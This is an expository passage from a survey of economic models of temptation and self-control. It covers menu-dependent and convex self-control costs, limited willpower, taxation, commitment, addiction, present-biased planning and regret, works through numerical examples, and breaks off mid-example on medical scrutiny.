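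For agents like her, an observer can also learn more about the odds from the extra choice. Stovall gives a two-period ranking that fits two different random self-control models. In one, a particular taste governs the agent's later choice half the time, and in the other, two-thirds of the time. An observer can tell which is right from the agent's ranking of sets of menus, as long as what the agent considers best never varies. Dekel and Lipman (2012) found that a ranking of menus fits at most one random Strotz model, so that model avoids the problem even with two periods.

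All of this depends on temptation arising only in the last period. In Kopylov and Noor's model, temptation is already present in the middle period, and the agent wants to commit at the start. The owner of a frozen credit card is in the same position if she is already thinking about what she wants to buy when she opens the freezer.

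## What if resisting gets harder as temptation grows?

Gul and Pesendorfer's dieter has a self-control cost proportional to the gap in v, so doubling the gap doubles the cost. She therefore always orders the dish with the highest u + v, and her orders satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that an agent who picks x over y from one menu never picks y over x from another. Adding a third dish to a menu may tempt her to order it, but it can't make her switch between the other two.

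In *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2015) doubt that tempted people are this consistent. Someone may skip dessert if the only option is a small piece of cake, but eat the small piece as a compromise if there is also a large one. Lipman and Pesendorfer give a numerical example of a case like this.

| Dish | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish | 10 | 0 |
| Small dessert | 5 | 2 |
| Large dessert | −4 | 4 |

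Suppose the self-control cost is the gap in v multiplied by the highest v on the menu. On the menu {healthy, small}, the highest v is 2. The healthy dish gives the dieter 10 − (2 × 2) = 6 and the small dessert gives her 5, so she orders the healthy dish. Adding the large dessert raises the highest v to 4. The healthy dish now gives her 10 − (4 × 4) = −6, the small dessert 5 − (4 × 2) = −3, and the large dessert −4, so she orders the small dessert.

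No fixed weight on v could produce both orders, because with a weight of k she would compare 10 with 5 + 2k at either menu. Uncertainty about her cravings couldn't produce them either, because a longer menu still could not make her order the small dessert more often.

There is some evidence of such switches. Noor and Takeoka cite an experiment by John List in which people with $10 could give up to $5 of it to someone who had $5. They gave $1 on average. When they could also take $1 from the other person, few did, but the average gift fell to zero. Perhaps the chance to take money made selfishness harder to resist, or perhaps giving nothing looked less mean once taking was possible.

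In *Reference-dependent self-control*, Borah and Garg (2022) discuss a 2008 study of soft drinks that is harder to fit. The basic menu had cups of 16, 21 and 32 ounces. Of the people who chose 32 ounces when a 44-ounce cup was also available, 28 percent chose 21 ounces from the basic menu, which resembles the dessert example. But of those who chose 16 ounces when a 12-ounce cup was also available, 23 percent chose 21 ounces from the basic menu. If larger drinks are more tempting, adding a 12-ounce cup leaves the highest v unchanged, so it should not affect the choice among the other sizes.

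Borah and Garg propose that people first rule out options whose u is too low compared with the best and worst on the menu, then choose the most tempting of the rest. Having a 12-ounce cup on the menu can make 21 ounces look excessive, and having a 44-ounce cup can make 32 look acceptable. But people may judge sizes this way without feeling tempted, so the drink-size study is weak evidence for any model of self-control.

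### Two ways for the cost to rise

Let m be the highest v on menu A. Noor and Takeoka's menu-dependent model is

U(A) = max [u(x) − ψ(m) × (m − v(x))],

where ψ never decreases as m rises. In the dessert example, ψ(m) = m. The idea is that a very tempting dish sets off a craving that makes everything harder to resist.

An earlier model, from Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, has convex costs:

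U(A) = max [u(x) − φ(m − v(x))].

Here φ(0) = 0 and φ rises at an increasing rate, so each further step away from temptation is harder than the last. This convexity matters only for gaps that the agent sometimes resists. If φ squares the gap, the dieter orders the same desserts as before but values some menus differently.

| Menu | She orders | Worth with convex costs | Worth with menu-dependent costs |
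|---|---|---|---|
| {healthy, small} | Healthy | 6 | 6 |
| {healthy, large} | Large | −4 | −4 |
| {small, large} | Small | 1 | −3 |
| {healthy, small, large} | Small | 1 | −3 |

Choosing the small dessert over the large one means overcoming a gap of 2, the same as choosing the healthy dish over the small dessert. With convex costs, overcoming this gap lowers her utility by 4 in both cases. With menu-dependent costs, it lowers her utility by 8 when the large dessert is on the menu. An observer could tell the models apart by finding out how much she would give up to have the large dessert removed from {small, large}.

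Both formulas compare every choice with the same most tempting dish. Noor and Takeoka mention a model by Wojciech Olszewski that relaxes this. Eating cake may make the dieter want ice cream, which would not have tempted her if she were eating salad. In Olszewski's model, how she ranks temptations depends on the dish she eats, and the self-control cost depends on both that dish and what tempts her most while she eats it. The model can therefore allow rising costs. His axioms concern menus of definite options, not lotteries, so they don't include independence.

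### Why independence fails

Most extensions of Gul and Pesendorfer's model drop set betweenness and keep independence. Noor and Takeoka do the reverse. Set betweenness puts no limit on how fast the self-control cost rises, but independence requires it to be linear.

Suppose the dieter has convex costs and a coin toss decides whether she gets her order or a glass of water, for which u and v are both 0. If the toss comes before she orders, she has an even chance of facing {healthy, small}, which is worth 6, so her prospects are worth 3. If she orders first, she chooses between half a chance of the healthy dish, with an expected u of 5 and v of 0, and half a chance of the small dessert, with an expected u of 2.5 and v of 1. The gap in v is now 1, and resisting costs her 1. She orders the healthy dish, and the menu is worth 5 − 1 = 4.

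So she would rather order before the coin lands. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument for independence assumed she wouldn't care when she ordered. Halving the chance of getting her order halves the gap in v, but the cost of resisting falls from 4 to 1, whereas independence requires it to fall only to 2.

With menu-dependent costs, it also matters what she gets if she doesn't get her order. If she would get water, ordering first is again worth 4. If she would get the large dessert, ordering the healthy option has a u of 3 and a v of 2, while ordering the small dessert has a u of 0.5 and a v of 3. Resisting now costs 3 × 1 = 3, which would leave her with 0, so she orders the small dessert and the menu is worth 0.5. Independence would make it worth 1, the average of 6 and −4, but the unavoidable half chance of a large dessert makes the small one harder to refuse.

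Noor and Takeoka still apply independence to singleton menus and to which options tempt which. They need this much for u and v to be expected-utility functions. Any broader use of independence needs a separate justification, and temptation gives some reason to reject such use.

### The pull of a certain prize

Convex costs can explain a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second choice divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so an expected-utility agent would not switch.

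Noor and Takeoka suggest that the safer option is the tempting one. For example, let u be the prize in thousands of dollars and v be 3 for either prize and 0 for nothing, so that v reflects only the chance of winning something. Let φ square the gap.

| Option | u | v | Self-control cost | u minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 2.84 |
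| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

The agent takes the certain prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, because the gain from resisting falls to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05, while the cost falls to a sixteenth. With linear costs, both would fall to a quarter, and the agent would make the same choice each time.

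The same reasoning fits an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, in which people who would take a small reward now over a larger one later tended to prefer the larger one once both rewards were equally uncertain. Fudenberg and Levine reach similar conclusions with a model in which a patient long-run self restrains impulsive short-run selves. Their *Self Control, Risk Aversion, and the Allais Paradox* (2006) calibrates such a model and reports a good quantitative fit to experiments on risk.

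Noor and Takeoka say that more experiments are needed before anyone can claim that convex costs explain these findings. People who distort probabilities can show the Allais pattern without any temptation. A ranking of menus would be more informative than the choices made from them. In the example above, the agent values being bound to the 80 percent gamble at 3.2 and having both options at 3, so the agent would pay to have the certain $3,000 taken away, while someone who simply likes certainty would not.

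### A fixed stock of willpower

In a model from Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019), in *Willpower and compromise effect*, the agent resists temptation at no cost up to a limit and can't resist beyond it. The agent has a stock of willpower w and chooses the option with the highest u among those that satisfy

max v(y) − v(x) ≤ w.

Their example is a customer collecting a rental car. In advance he ranks economy above mid-size and mid-size above luxury, but the temptation values v are 0, 2 and 4 respectively.

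| Stock of willpower | Choice from {economy, mid-size} | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mid-size | Luxury |
| 3 | Economy | Mid-size |
| 5 | Economy | Economy |

With a willpower stock of 3, he makes the same kind of compromise as the dieter. He would be a Strotz agent if he had no willpower and a standard agent if he had plenty.

Limited willpower is the extreme case of convex costs, in which φ is zero up to w and infinite above it. A customer with limited willpower wants an option removed only if he could then choose something better. With a willpower stock of 3, he would like the luxury car removed from the full list, because he could then take the economy car. But he has no reason to want the mid-size car removed from {economy, mid-size}, because resisting it doesn't make him worse off. A customer with convex costs would pay to have it removed even if he would have resisted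 it.

Later choices can also distinguish the models, but only with at least four options. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which φ squares the gap:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5.5 | 0 |
| b | 2.5 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 2.5 |

An agent with convex self-control costs chooses a from {a, c} and b from {b, d}, but chooses c from {a, b, c, d}, even though c has lower utility u than both a and b. An agent with limited willpower would not do this, because the u-value of its choice from a combined menu always lies between the u-values of its choices from the two parts.

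### Selling to people with limited willpower

Masatlioglu and colleagues' model requires only how the agent ranks single options and what the agent later chooses, so it also applies to naive agents. They use it to work out what a monopolist would offer customers who think they have no self-control problem. The customer signs a contract that lists several products and their prices, and later picks one. They assume that a higher price lowers u and v by the same amount, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

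For example, suppose a rental firm deals in whole dollars and its customer has a willpower stock of 15.

| Car | u before price | v before price | Cost to the firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Mid-size | 60 | 80 | 45 | 79 |
| Luxury | 60 | 110 | 80 | 94 |

He signs because he expects to take the economy car, which is worth exactly its price to him. At the counter, v minus the price is 0 for the economy car, 1 for the mid-size and 16 for the luxury. Choosing the economy car would take 16 units of willpower, and he has 15. Choosing the mid-size car takes 15, and he prefers it to the luxury one, so he pays $79 for a car he valued at $60 when he signed.

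The firm earns $34, compared with the $20 it would earn by offering only the economy car. If it offered only the economy and mid-size cars, it could charge at most $64 for the mid-size, because the customer could resist it at a higher price. The firm includes the luxury car only to make the economy car too hard for him to choose. He doesn't take the luxury car, and neither he nor the firm expects him to.

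A little more willpower would not help him. If his stock were 25, the firm would cut the price of the luxury car to $84 and still sell him the mid-size for $79. But with a stock of 50, he would have enough willpower to choose the economy car unless the luxury car cost less than $60. At that price the luxury car would be worth buying even by u, and the firm would lose money on it. So the firm sells him the economy car for $50, and his naivety doesn't harm him.

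The firm would also offer only the economy car to a sophisticated customer. A customer who knows his willpower is limited but overestimates how much he has gets the same contract as a fully naive one.

In *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019) solve the same problem for naive customers with convex self-control costs. If φ is strictly convex, three offers always earn the firm more than one or two, and the firm never sells the product with the highest u minus production cost. With linear self-control costs, two offers are enough.

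### Paying to restrain a bias

The models so far take temptation as given, and the agent can only resist it or give in. An agent might instead try to change what will tempt it. Nehring (2006), in *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*, treats self-control as a preference over preferences. The dieter would rather be someone who wants the healthy dish, and that wish partly governs her behavior.

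Mihm and Ozbek, in *Mood-driven choices and self-regulation*, a 2018 article, let the agent make a costly effort to regulate itself. If P is a probability distribution over the temptation utilities that may govern the later choice, then

U(A) = max [R(A, P) − c(P)],

where R(A, P) is what the menu is worth in the random Strotz model and c(P) is the cost of the effort needed to bring about P. The agent chooses P after it knows the menu, so it makes more effort when more is at stake.

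Suppose the dieter eats the most tempting dish unless she makes an effort that costs 6 and removes all temptation. At {healthy, small}, the effort would gain her only 10 − 5 = 5, less than it costs, so she eats the small dessert. With the large dessert added, giving in would leave her with −4 and making the effort with 10 − 6 = 4, so she makes the effort and eats the healthy dish. Her choices again violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but here adding the large dessert improves her diet, whereas with rising self-control costs it made her diet worse.

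The two approaches also predict different choices when the dieter may not get what she orders. Suppose she chooses from {healthy, large} but has only a one-quarter chance of getting her order, and otherwise gets water. The effort of resisting would gain her 3.5 and still cost 6, so she orders the large dessert, although she would order the healthy dish if she were certain to get it. The dieter with convex costs can't resist the large dessert when she is certain to get it, but at a one-quarter chance the gap in v is only 1, so she orders the healthy dish.

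The effort of resisting can therefore also produce the Allais pattern when the agent thinks the certain $3,000 is better but is tempted by the gamble. The agent makes the effort to resist when the stakes are high but not when the chances of winning are small. This agent would pay in advance to have the gamble removed, while Noor and Takeoka's agent would pay to have the certain prize removed.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka, 2025) extends Mihm and Ozbek's model to two people. A principal chooses a menu, and an agent with different tastes later chooses from it. Before the agent chooses, the principal can acquire information that both will see and then reduce the agent's bias, each at a cost. The principal may want a shorter menu because of the bias and a longer one because of the information. If the agent has no bias, only the cost of information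 remains, as in rational inattention.

Higashi and colleagues show that an observer can recover, for both costs, at least the smallest values consistent with the principal's ranking of menus. For instance, the cost of bringing about P is the largest amount by which R(A, P) exceeds U(A) across all menus A where information has no value.

Even free information can make the principal worse off. Suppose a manager values keeping the present supplier at 1 and an employee values it at 0. A new supplier is equally likely to be lavish, which is worth −1 to the manager and 1 to the employee, or stingy, which is worth 0 to the manager and −1 to the employee. Without information, the employee is indifferent and stays with the present supplier, as the manager would like. If the employee learns which type the new supplier is before choosing, they switch when it is lavish, and the manager's expected utility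 falls from 1 to 0.

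## What changes when commitment is repeated or itself hard?

The dieter has so far chosen one menu and eaten one lunch, but savers and smokers face temptation every day, and what they do today affects tomorrow's options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2004) extend their model to such cases in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*. An option is now a pair (c, z), where c is consumption today and z is the menu for tomorrow. For example, if a saver who has 100 spends 60 today, tomorrow's menu is whatever the remaining 40 will buy.

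The model has three equations:

- U(c, z) = u(c) + δW(z)
- V(c, z) = v(c)
- W(x) = max [U(c, z) + V(c, z)] − max V(c, z)

Both maxima range over the options in x. The last equation is the two-period formula, with W(x) as the value of menu x. W also appears in the first equation because the value of today's choice includes the value of tomorrow's menu, minus all later self-control costs. δ, between 0 and 1, is the ordinary discount factor for the next day. V has no term for the future, so only today's consumption tempts the agent.

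The saver is therefore most tempted to spend everything she can get. If she has 100 and spends 60, her self-control cost is v(100) − v(60). A credit line of 50 raises this cost to v(150) − v(60) even if she never borrows, so she may welcome a credit limit she would never reach. Gul and Pesendorfer find that removing constraints that do not bind can change consumption and prices in an economy.

Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2010), in *Temptation and Taxation*, use a version in which temptation takes some account of the future:

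- U(c, z) = ln c + δW(z)
- V(c, z) = σ[ln c + βδW(z)]

Here σ is the strength of temptation (they write γ), and β, between 0 and 1, is an extra discount that temptation applies to everything after today. If β is 0, only today's consumption tempts the agent. If β is 1, V is a multiple of U, so temptation never conflicts with the agent's own view. As σ grows, the agent comes to behave like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter. (Lipman and Pesendorfer print V without σ on its second term, but then β = 1 would not give the standard agent.)

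### A subsidy on capital

According to a well-known result of Chamley and Judd, a government should not tax capital in the long run. Krusell and colleagues show that this fails when households are tempted. Suppose the government sets a tax rate τ, so that a unit of capital costs a household 1 + τ, and returns the revenue in equal lump sums. Over a long horizon, the best rate is

τ = −σ(1 − β) / [1 + σ + (δ/(1 − δ)) × (1 + βσ)].

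This is negative whenever σ is above 0 and β is below 1, so the government should subsidise capital and pay for it with a lump-sum tax.

Let σ be 1, β be 0.5 and δ be 0.95. The formula gives −0.5/30.5, a subsidy of about 1.6 percent. We can check this against the household's spending. Each year it spends 2/30.5, or 6.56 percent, of its lifetime wealth, but in advance it would choose 5 percent. Its spending therefore grows each year by a factor of 0.9344 times the return on capital, but it would like 0.95 times. Cutting the price of capital to 0.9344/0.95 = 0.984 raises spending growth to the rate it would like.

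If the horizon is finite, the best subsidy rises over time, because temptation's extra weight on today matters more when less of the future remains. With the same numbers, it is 25 percent at the last saving decision. Krusell and colleagues say a subsidy helps because it makes giving in to temptation less attractive. With logarithmic utility, though, the self-control cost is the same at every tax rate, so the whole gain comes from what households actually save.

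### Why a smoker may refuse to commit

A subsidy works without anyone having to choose a smaller menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, that choice would be easy because tomorrow's menu cannot tempt anyone today. A smoker who could remove tomorrow's cigarettes at no cost would always do it.

Noor (2005), in *Commitment and Self-Control*, points out that people often turn down chances to commit themselves. Alcoholics who want treatment with disulfiram, a drug that causes a reaction to even a little alcohol, often fail to take it. After a 1986 tax reform ended the tax benefits of some American retirement accounts for higher earners, contributions fell by 62 percent, although the penalties for early withdrawal stayed the same.

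A naive smoker might refuse because she doesn't expect to be tempted. Noor's smoker knows exactly what will happen, but tomorrow's cigarettes already tempt her today. His model keeps the equations for U and W and changes V to

V(c, z) = v(c) + γ max V(c′, z′),

where the maximum ranges over the options in z. Temptation values tomorrow's menu by its most tempting option, and γ is the discount factor that temptation applies to it.

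Suppose not smoking has a u of 4 and a v of 0, and smoking has a u of 1 and a v of 5. If cigarettes are available tomorrow, she will smoke, since 1 + 5 is more than 4 + 0. Today she chooses between {not smoke} and {not smoke, smoke} for tomorrow. Let δ be 0.9 and γ be 0.6, and ignore everything else.

- Committing is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, but refusing the more tempting menu costs her 0.6 × 5 = 3, which leaves 0.6.
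- Keeping the cigarettes is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and takes no self-control.

An agent commits to a smaller menu x instead of y if the gain in W, divided by the reduction in the highest V, exceeds γ/δ. Here the gain is 3 and the reduction is 5, so the ratio is 0.6. This is less than γ/δ, which is 0.67, so she keeps the cigarettes.

If smoking had a v of only 2, she would resist it tomorrow at a self-control cost of 2. Removing smoking from the menu would raise W by 2 and lower the highest V by 2, so she would commit, since γ is less than δ. Any smoker who would resist would commit for the same reason, so as long as γ is less than δ, only smokers who would give in refuse to commit.

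She is more willing to commit when the commitment starts later. If it starts in two days, the gain is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 and the self-control cost is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, so she accepts. But the commitment must be binding, because tomorrow she would want to cancel it.

Noor finds some support for temptation at a distance in experiments on choice reversals. If only immediate rewards tempted people, delaying both rewards by one period would be enough to reverse a choice between them, but one experiment found a reversal only at a delay of almost three and a half years. In another, by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it when hungry, 78 percent of people who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56 percent of those who had just eaten. These figures fit equally well with the usual explanation, that people overestimate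 how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones.

### Doubts when the time comes to commit

*Commitments and Weak Resolve* (Kopylov and Noor, 2016) describes a compulsive gambler who would rather see a film than gamble, but starts to have doubts when deciding where to go. He wonders whether a little gambling is fine, or whether he will find it easy to stop. He then goes to the casino and gambles too much.

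Their model has three periods. The agent has a clear view of its goals in the first, picks a menu in the second and picks an option in the third. If A is the set of menus available in the second period, its value in the first is

U₀(A) = max [U(a) + V(a)] − max V(b),

where a and b range over the menus in A, and U(a) is a menu's value in the two-period self-control model. In one version,

V(a) = κU(a) + λ max v(y),

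where y ranges over the options in a. The number λ measures how much the coming temptation attracts the agent to a menu, and κ measures how much the agent's earlier judgement of the menu restrains that attraction. Kopylov and Noor treat κ/λ as the agent's degree of resolve.

For the smoker, {not smoke} has a U of 4 and {not smoke, smoke} has a U of 1. Let λ be 0.7.

| κ | V of {not smoke} | V of {not smoke, smoke} | Her choice of menu | Value in the first period |
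|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | Keeps the cigarettes and smokes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Commits, at a self-control cost of 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5 | Commits at no cost | 4 |

In the last row, she would smoke if she had cigarettes, but having them available tomorrow doesn't tempt her today. Noor's earlier model rules this out, because in that model any menu that contains a temptation is itself tempting.

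Kopylov and Noor describe the gambler by allowing V to include other considerations, such as the highest value of u on the menu. If we add max u(x) to V for the smoker in the first row, U + V is 8.5 for keeping both options, 8 for committing not to smoke and 5.5 for committing to smoke. So she keeps both options open, as if she might not smoke, and then smokes.

Such doubts can also make it worthwhile to adopt a resolution one expects to break. In one of Kopylov and Noor's examples, a person chooses between staying at home, where they can exercise a little or lie on the couch, and going to the gym, where they can exercise a little or do a full workout.

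| Activity | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A little exercise | 20 | 50 |
| Couch | 0 | 100 |
| Full workout | 30 | 0 |

Let V be twice the highest u on the menu plus the highest v. Home has a U of 0, because she would lie on the couch, and a V of 140. The gym has a U of 20 and a V of 110. She stays at home because U + V is 140 for home and 130 for the gym.

Now suppose she makes a resolution that lowers u by 15 for anything less than a full workout. Home then has a U of −15 and a V of 110, while the gym has a U of 5 and its V is unchanged. She goes to the gym without any struggle, exercises a little and incurs the penalty. This leaves her with 5 instead of 0. Gul and Pesendorfer's two-period agent would never adopt a penalty it expected to incur, but Kopylov and Noor cite a survey in which only 12 percent of people kept any of their New Year's resolutions.

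### Addiction

In these models, smoking today doesn't make tomorrow's cigarettes harder to resist, but in models of addiction it does, because past consumption raises the weight on temptation. Suppose u is as before, and v for smoking is 2 if the agent did not smoke the day before and 5 if she did. Suppose also that there are two days, with no discounting, and that only the present day's cigarettes tempt her.

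| Cigarettes available | Value if she smoked yesterday | Value if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Both days | 2 | 4 |
| Second day only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither day | 8 | 8 |

Someone who smoked yesterday will smoke on both days if she can. Removing the first day's cigarettes makes her better off by 4, of which 3 comes on the first day and 1 on the second, when she is able to resist. Someone who did not smoke yesterday would resist on both days, and removing the first day's cigarettes makes her better off by only 2.

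These are the same two strengths of temptation as in the example of Noor's model, where the smoker refused to commit when v was 5 but would have accepted when it was 2. Addiction can therefore make commitment more valuable and harder to choose. If only immediate consumption tempted people, an addict who turned down free treatment would necessarily be content with the addiction. Noor argues that such an addict may be very unhappy, and that controlling the supply of drugs may help more than offering ways to commit.

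### Deleting edges from a graph

Some tasks, such as writing a report, involve a long series of different decisions. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, represent such a task as a graph of points joined by one-way edges, with no loops. Each edge has a cost, and the agent must get from the start to the finish. At every point, the agent sees the edges leading out of it as b times as costly as they are, where b is greater than 1. The agent is sophisticated, so it knows this will happen at later points too.

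Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such an agent never incurs more than b times the cost of the best route. The proof works backwards from the finish. Suppose the best route from some point has a next edge that costs c and a remainder that costs r, and we have already shown that the agent would incur at most br over the remainder. Taking that edge then seems to cost at most bc + br in total. The agent takes whichever edge seems to have the lowest total cost, and no route costs more than it seems to, so the agent incurs at most b(c + r).

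For example, let b be 2, and suppose a report takes 1 unit of effort to write on Thursday, 1.9 on Friday and 3.61 on Saturday. A naive agent puts it off on Thursday and again on Friday, then writes it on Saturday with 3.61 units of effort. With more days, its loss can grow exponentially. A sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that if it waits, it won't write the report until Saturday. Since 3.61 is more than the 2 units that writing it now seems to take, it writes the report on Thursday.

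Sophistication can do much more harm when the agent is collecting rewards. Suppose the agent can take a single reward that starts at 1 today and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day for ten days, up to about 613. On the ninth day, the agent would take the reward, because it counts a present reward double and waiting another day would multiply the reward by only 1.9. A sophisticated agent foresees this on the eighth day, so it would take the reward then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so it takes 1 today. A naive agent expects to wait for the full 613 and holds out until the ninth day, when it takes about 323. A naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible reward.

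Deleting the option to take the reward on the ninth day raises the agent's reward from 1 to 613. On the eighth day, the agent now compares a reward of 170, which seems like 340, with 613, so it waits. It also waits on every earlier day.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version of this. In any graph with n > b points, and for any k > 2, deleting at most a fraction 2/k of the edges can guarantee the agent at least 1/n^k of the best reward. They divide the edges into k overlapping bands by the size of their rewards. Because each edge is in at most two bands, some band contains at most a fraction 2/k of the edges. They delete every edge in that band that is not on the best route. This leaves a wide gap between large and small rewards off that route, which limits how much reward the agent can lose because of its bias.

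The guarantee is weak for short tasks but becomes useful for long ones. The ten-day example has 12 points, so with k equal to 4 the guarantee is only 613/20,736, less than the agent gets with no deletions. If the reward grew for 49 days, the agent would get about one 46-trillionth of the best reward without deletions, while the guarantee would be about one 6.8-millionth.

An unwanted option can also stop an agent from starting a task. Let b be 2 again, and suppose the first stage of a job costs 3. The agent can then finish at once for 3, or put off the rest at no cost and finish later for 5. With a prize of 9, it would never finish later, because the cost of 5 would then seem like 10. It therefore expects to finish at once, so the job seems to cost (2 × 3) + 3 = 9, and the agent starts. With a prize of 10, it would be willing to finish later, so after the first stage it would put off the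 rest. The job then seems to cost (2 × 3) + 5 = 11, and the agent doesn't start. Without the option to delay, it would do the job for either prize.

Adding options can also help if they let the agent skip the points where it would go wrong. In the ten-day example, the agent would get the full 613 if an edge with no reward led straight from today to the last day. Kleinberg and colleagues show that adding such bypasses can guarantee at least 1/(bn) of the best reward in any graph, a better guarantee than they prove for deletion.

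## What reasons other than temptation favour a smaller menu?

A person who isn't tempted by anything on a menu may still prefer a shorter one, because she may later regret her choice if she learns that another option was better. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, models someone who foresees this regret and so wants fewer alternatives.

### Regret

Consider again an agent with two equally likely tastes, under which a is worth 10 or 0 and b is worth 0 or 8. The menu {a, b} was worth 9 when the agent learned its taste before choosing, but Sarver's agent has to choose first. If she chooses x from menu A and then learns that her utility function is u, her regret is

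K × [max u(y) − u(x)],

where y ranges over the options in A and K is the intensity of regret. She values a menu at the highest expected utility, minus regret, that she can get from it.

Let K be 1/2. The menus {a} and {b} are worth 5 and 4, since neither leaves her anything to regret. With {a, b}, she has two possibilities:

- Choosing a gives her 5 on average, but half the time she loses 1/2 × 8 = 4 to regret, which leaves 3.
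- Choosing b gives her 4 on average, but half the time she loses 1/2 × 10 = 5 to regret, which leaves 1.5.

She chooses a, so the pair is worth 3, less than either option alone. This violates set betweenness, which requires a value between 4 and 5. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent could not have this ranking, because she can always choose the most tempting option, which takes no self-control. In general the pair is worth 5 − 4K, so regret violates set betweenness here only if K is above 1/4. If her regret were weaker, her ranking of these menus would look just like that of a dieter with self-control.

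We can rewrite the value of a menu as

V(A) = (1 + K) × max E[u(x)] − K × E[max u(y)],

where E is the average over her possible tastes. Her choice affects only the first term, so she picks whatever has the highest expected utility, as she would if she never felt regret. Regret changes which menu she chooses but not what she chooses from it. An observer who saw only her orders would have no sign of it. The regret theories that Bell and Loomes and Sugden published in 1982 rely on choices from menus, so they can detect regret only if it takes a nonlinear form that alters those choices.

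Sarver's main axiom is dominance. If an agent would be at least as happy to commit to p as to q, then adding q to a menu that already has p never improves the menu. This makes sense for a regretful agent, who will still choose p over q but may later regret not choosing q. A ranking of menus fits the regret model if and only if it has no cycles and satisfies dominance, independence and a strong form of continuity. A tempted dieter can violate dominance, for example if she ranks frozen yogurt below broccoli but still prefers to have it added to a menu of broccoli and ice cream.

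We can't tell from an agent's ranking of menus how strongly she feels regret. Suppose a second agent has a K of 1 but only a one-half chance of having one of the two extreme tastes. Otherwise, a is worth 5 to her and b is worth 4. If she chooses a from the pair, she has a one-quarter chance of losing 8 to regret, so the pair is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her, as it is to the first agent. The two agents rank all menus alike, although the second feels regret twice as strongly and the first is more uncertain about her tastes.

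The menu {a} leaves no regret about the choice from it, but an agent who picks a restaurant that serves only a may still regret picking it if she then finds that she would have preferred b. Sarver allows for this by giving regret about the menu its own intensity, K₀, alongside K₁ for regret about the choice from it. The agent then ranks menus as if K were K₁/(1 + K₀). If K₀ and K₁ are both 1, she ranks them as if K were 1/2, because a shorter menu protects her from regret about the choice but exposes her to regret about the menu.

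### Is it regret or several temptations?

Regret is hard to distinguish from several temptations at once. Suppose a dieter's commitment utility is 5 for a and 4 for b, and she has two simultaneous cravings. Option a has a temptation utility of 2.5 under one craving, and b has a temptation utility of 2 under the other. If she chooses a from {a, b}, resisting b lowers her utility by 2, so the pair is worth 3 to her. She chooses the same option as the regretful agent and values {a}, {b} and {a, b} in the same way.

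Sarver proves that if the intensity of regret can depend on the agent's taste, the regret model and the model of simultaneous temptations allow exactly the same rankings of menus. The two models also imply the same later choices. Regret can alter those choices once its intensity varies. Suppose the agent with tastes for a and b regrets only missing b, with an intensity of 1/2. Choosing a then gives her 3 and choosing b gives her 4, so she chooses b, although she would rather commit to a.

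An experimenter might better distinguish regret from temptation by controlling what people find out after they choose. Someone who will never know whether b would have suited her better has less to regret, but b should tempt her just as much.

K may also not stay the same as a menu grows. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026), in *What you see is what you regret*, found that highlighting some options increased people's regret, but that highlighting more of them weakened it. They varied which options people noticed, so this is not a direct test of longer menus. Vaeth (2026), in *Attention and Regret*, concludes that the emotion that would best motivate people to think carefully is regret that is stronger in simpler problems. If longer menus are harder problems, K should fall as options are added, and the pair {a, b} may cause more regret than a menu of twenty dishes.

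People may also enjoy having chosen well, which gives them a reason to want longer menus. *Between commitment and flexibility* (Pennesi, 2021) adds elation, proportional to how far the chosen option beats the worst one available. If regret has intensity γ and elation has intensity θ, the menu {a, b} is worth 5 − 4γ + 5θ.

Now add an option c that the agent will never choose.

- If c is worth −1 when a is worth 10, and 8 when b is worth 8, it adds no regret but makes a look better in the first case. The menu gains θ/2.
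- If c is worth 0 and 9 instead, it adds regret and no elation. The menu loses γ/2.

An observer can therefore measure the two feelings separately. Pennesi suggests that elation might explain why some people buy a monthly gym pass and hardly use it, which economists often attribute to naivety. A single visit may feel like more of a success to someone with the expensive pass.

### Expecting to be judged in hindsight

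A physician may want fewer treatments available because she expects someone else to ask why she didn't choose the one that would have worked best. Paul Cheung and Zichang Wang study this motive in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*. Their agent picks a menu, receives private information and chooses an option, and only then does the truth come out. The scrutiny cost has the same form as Sarver's regret, but because the agent learns something before choosing, the value of a menu is

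V(A) = (1 + K) × I(A) − K × H(A).

Here I(A) is the expected utility of choosing well on the information she will have, H(A) is the expected utility she could get if she knew the whole truth, and K is the intensity of scrutiny. The formula is the same whether an outsider judges her or she judges herself.

In Cheung and Wang's example, two types of patient are equally common, and the value of a treatment depends on the type.

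| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

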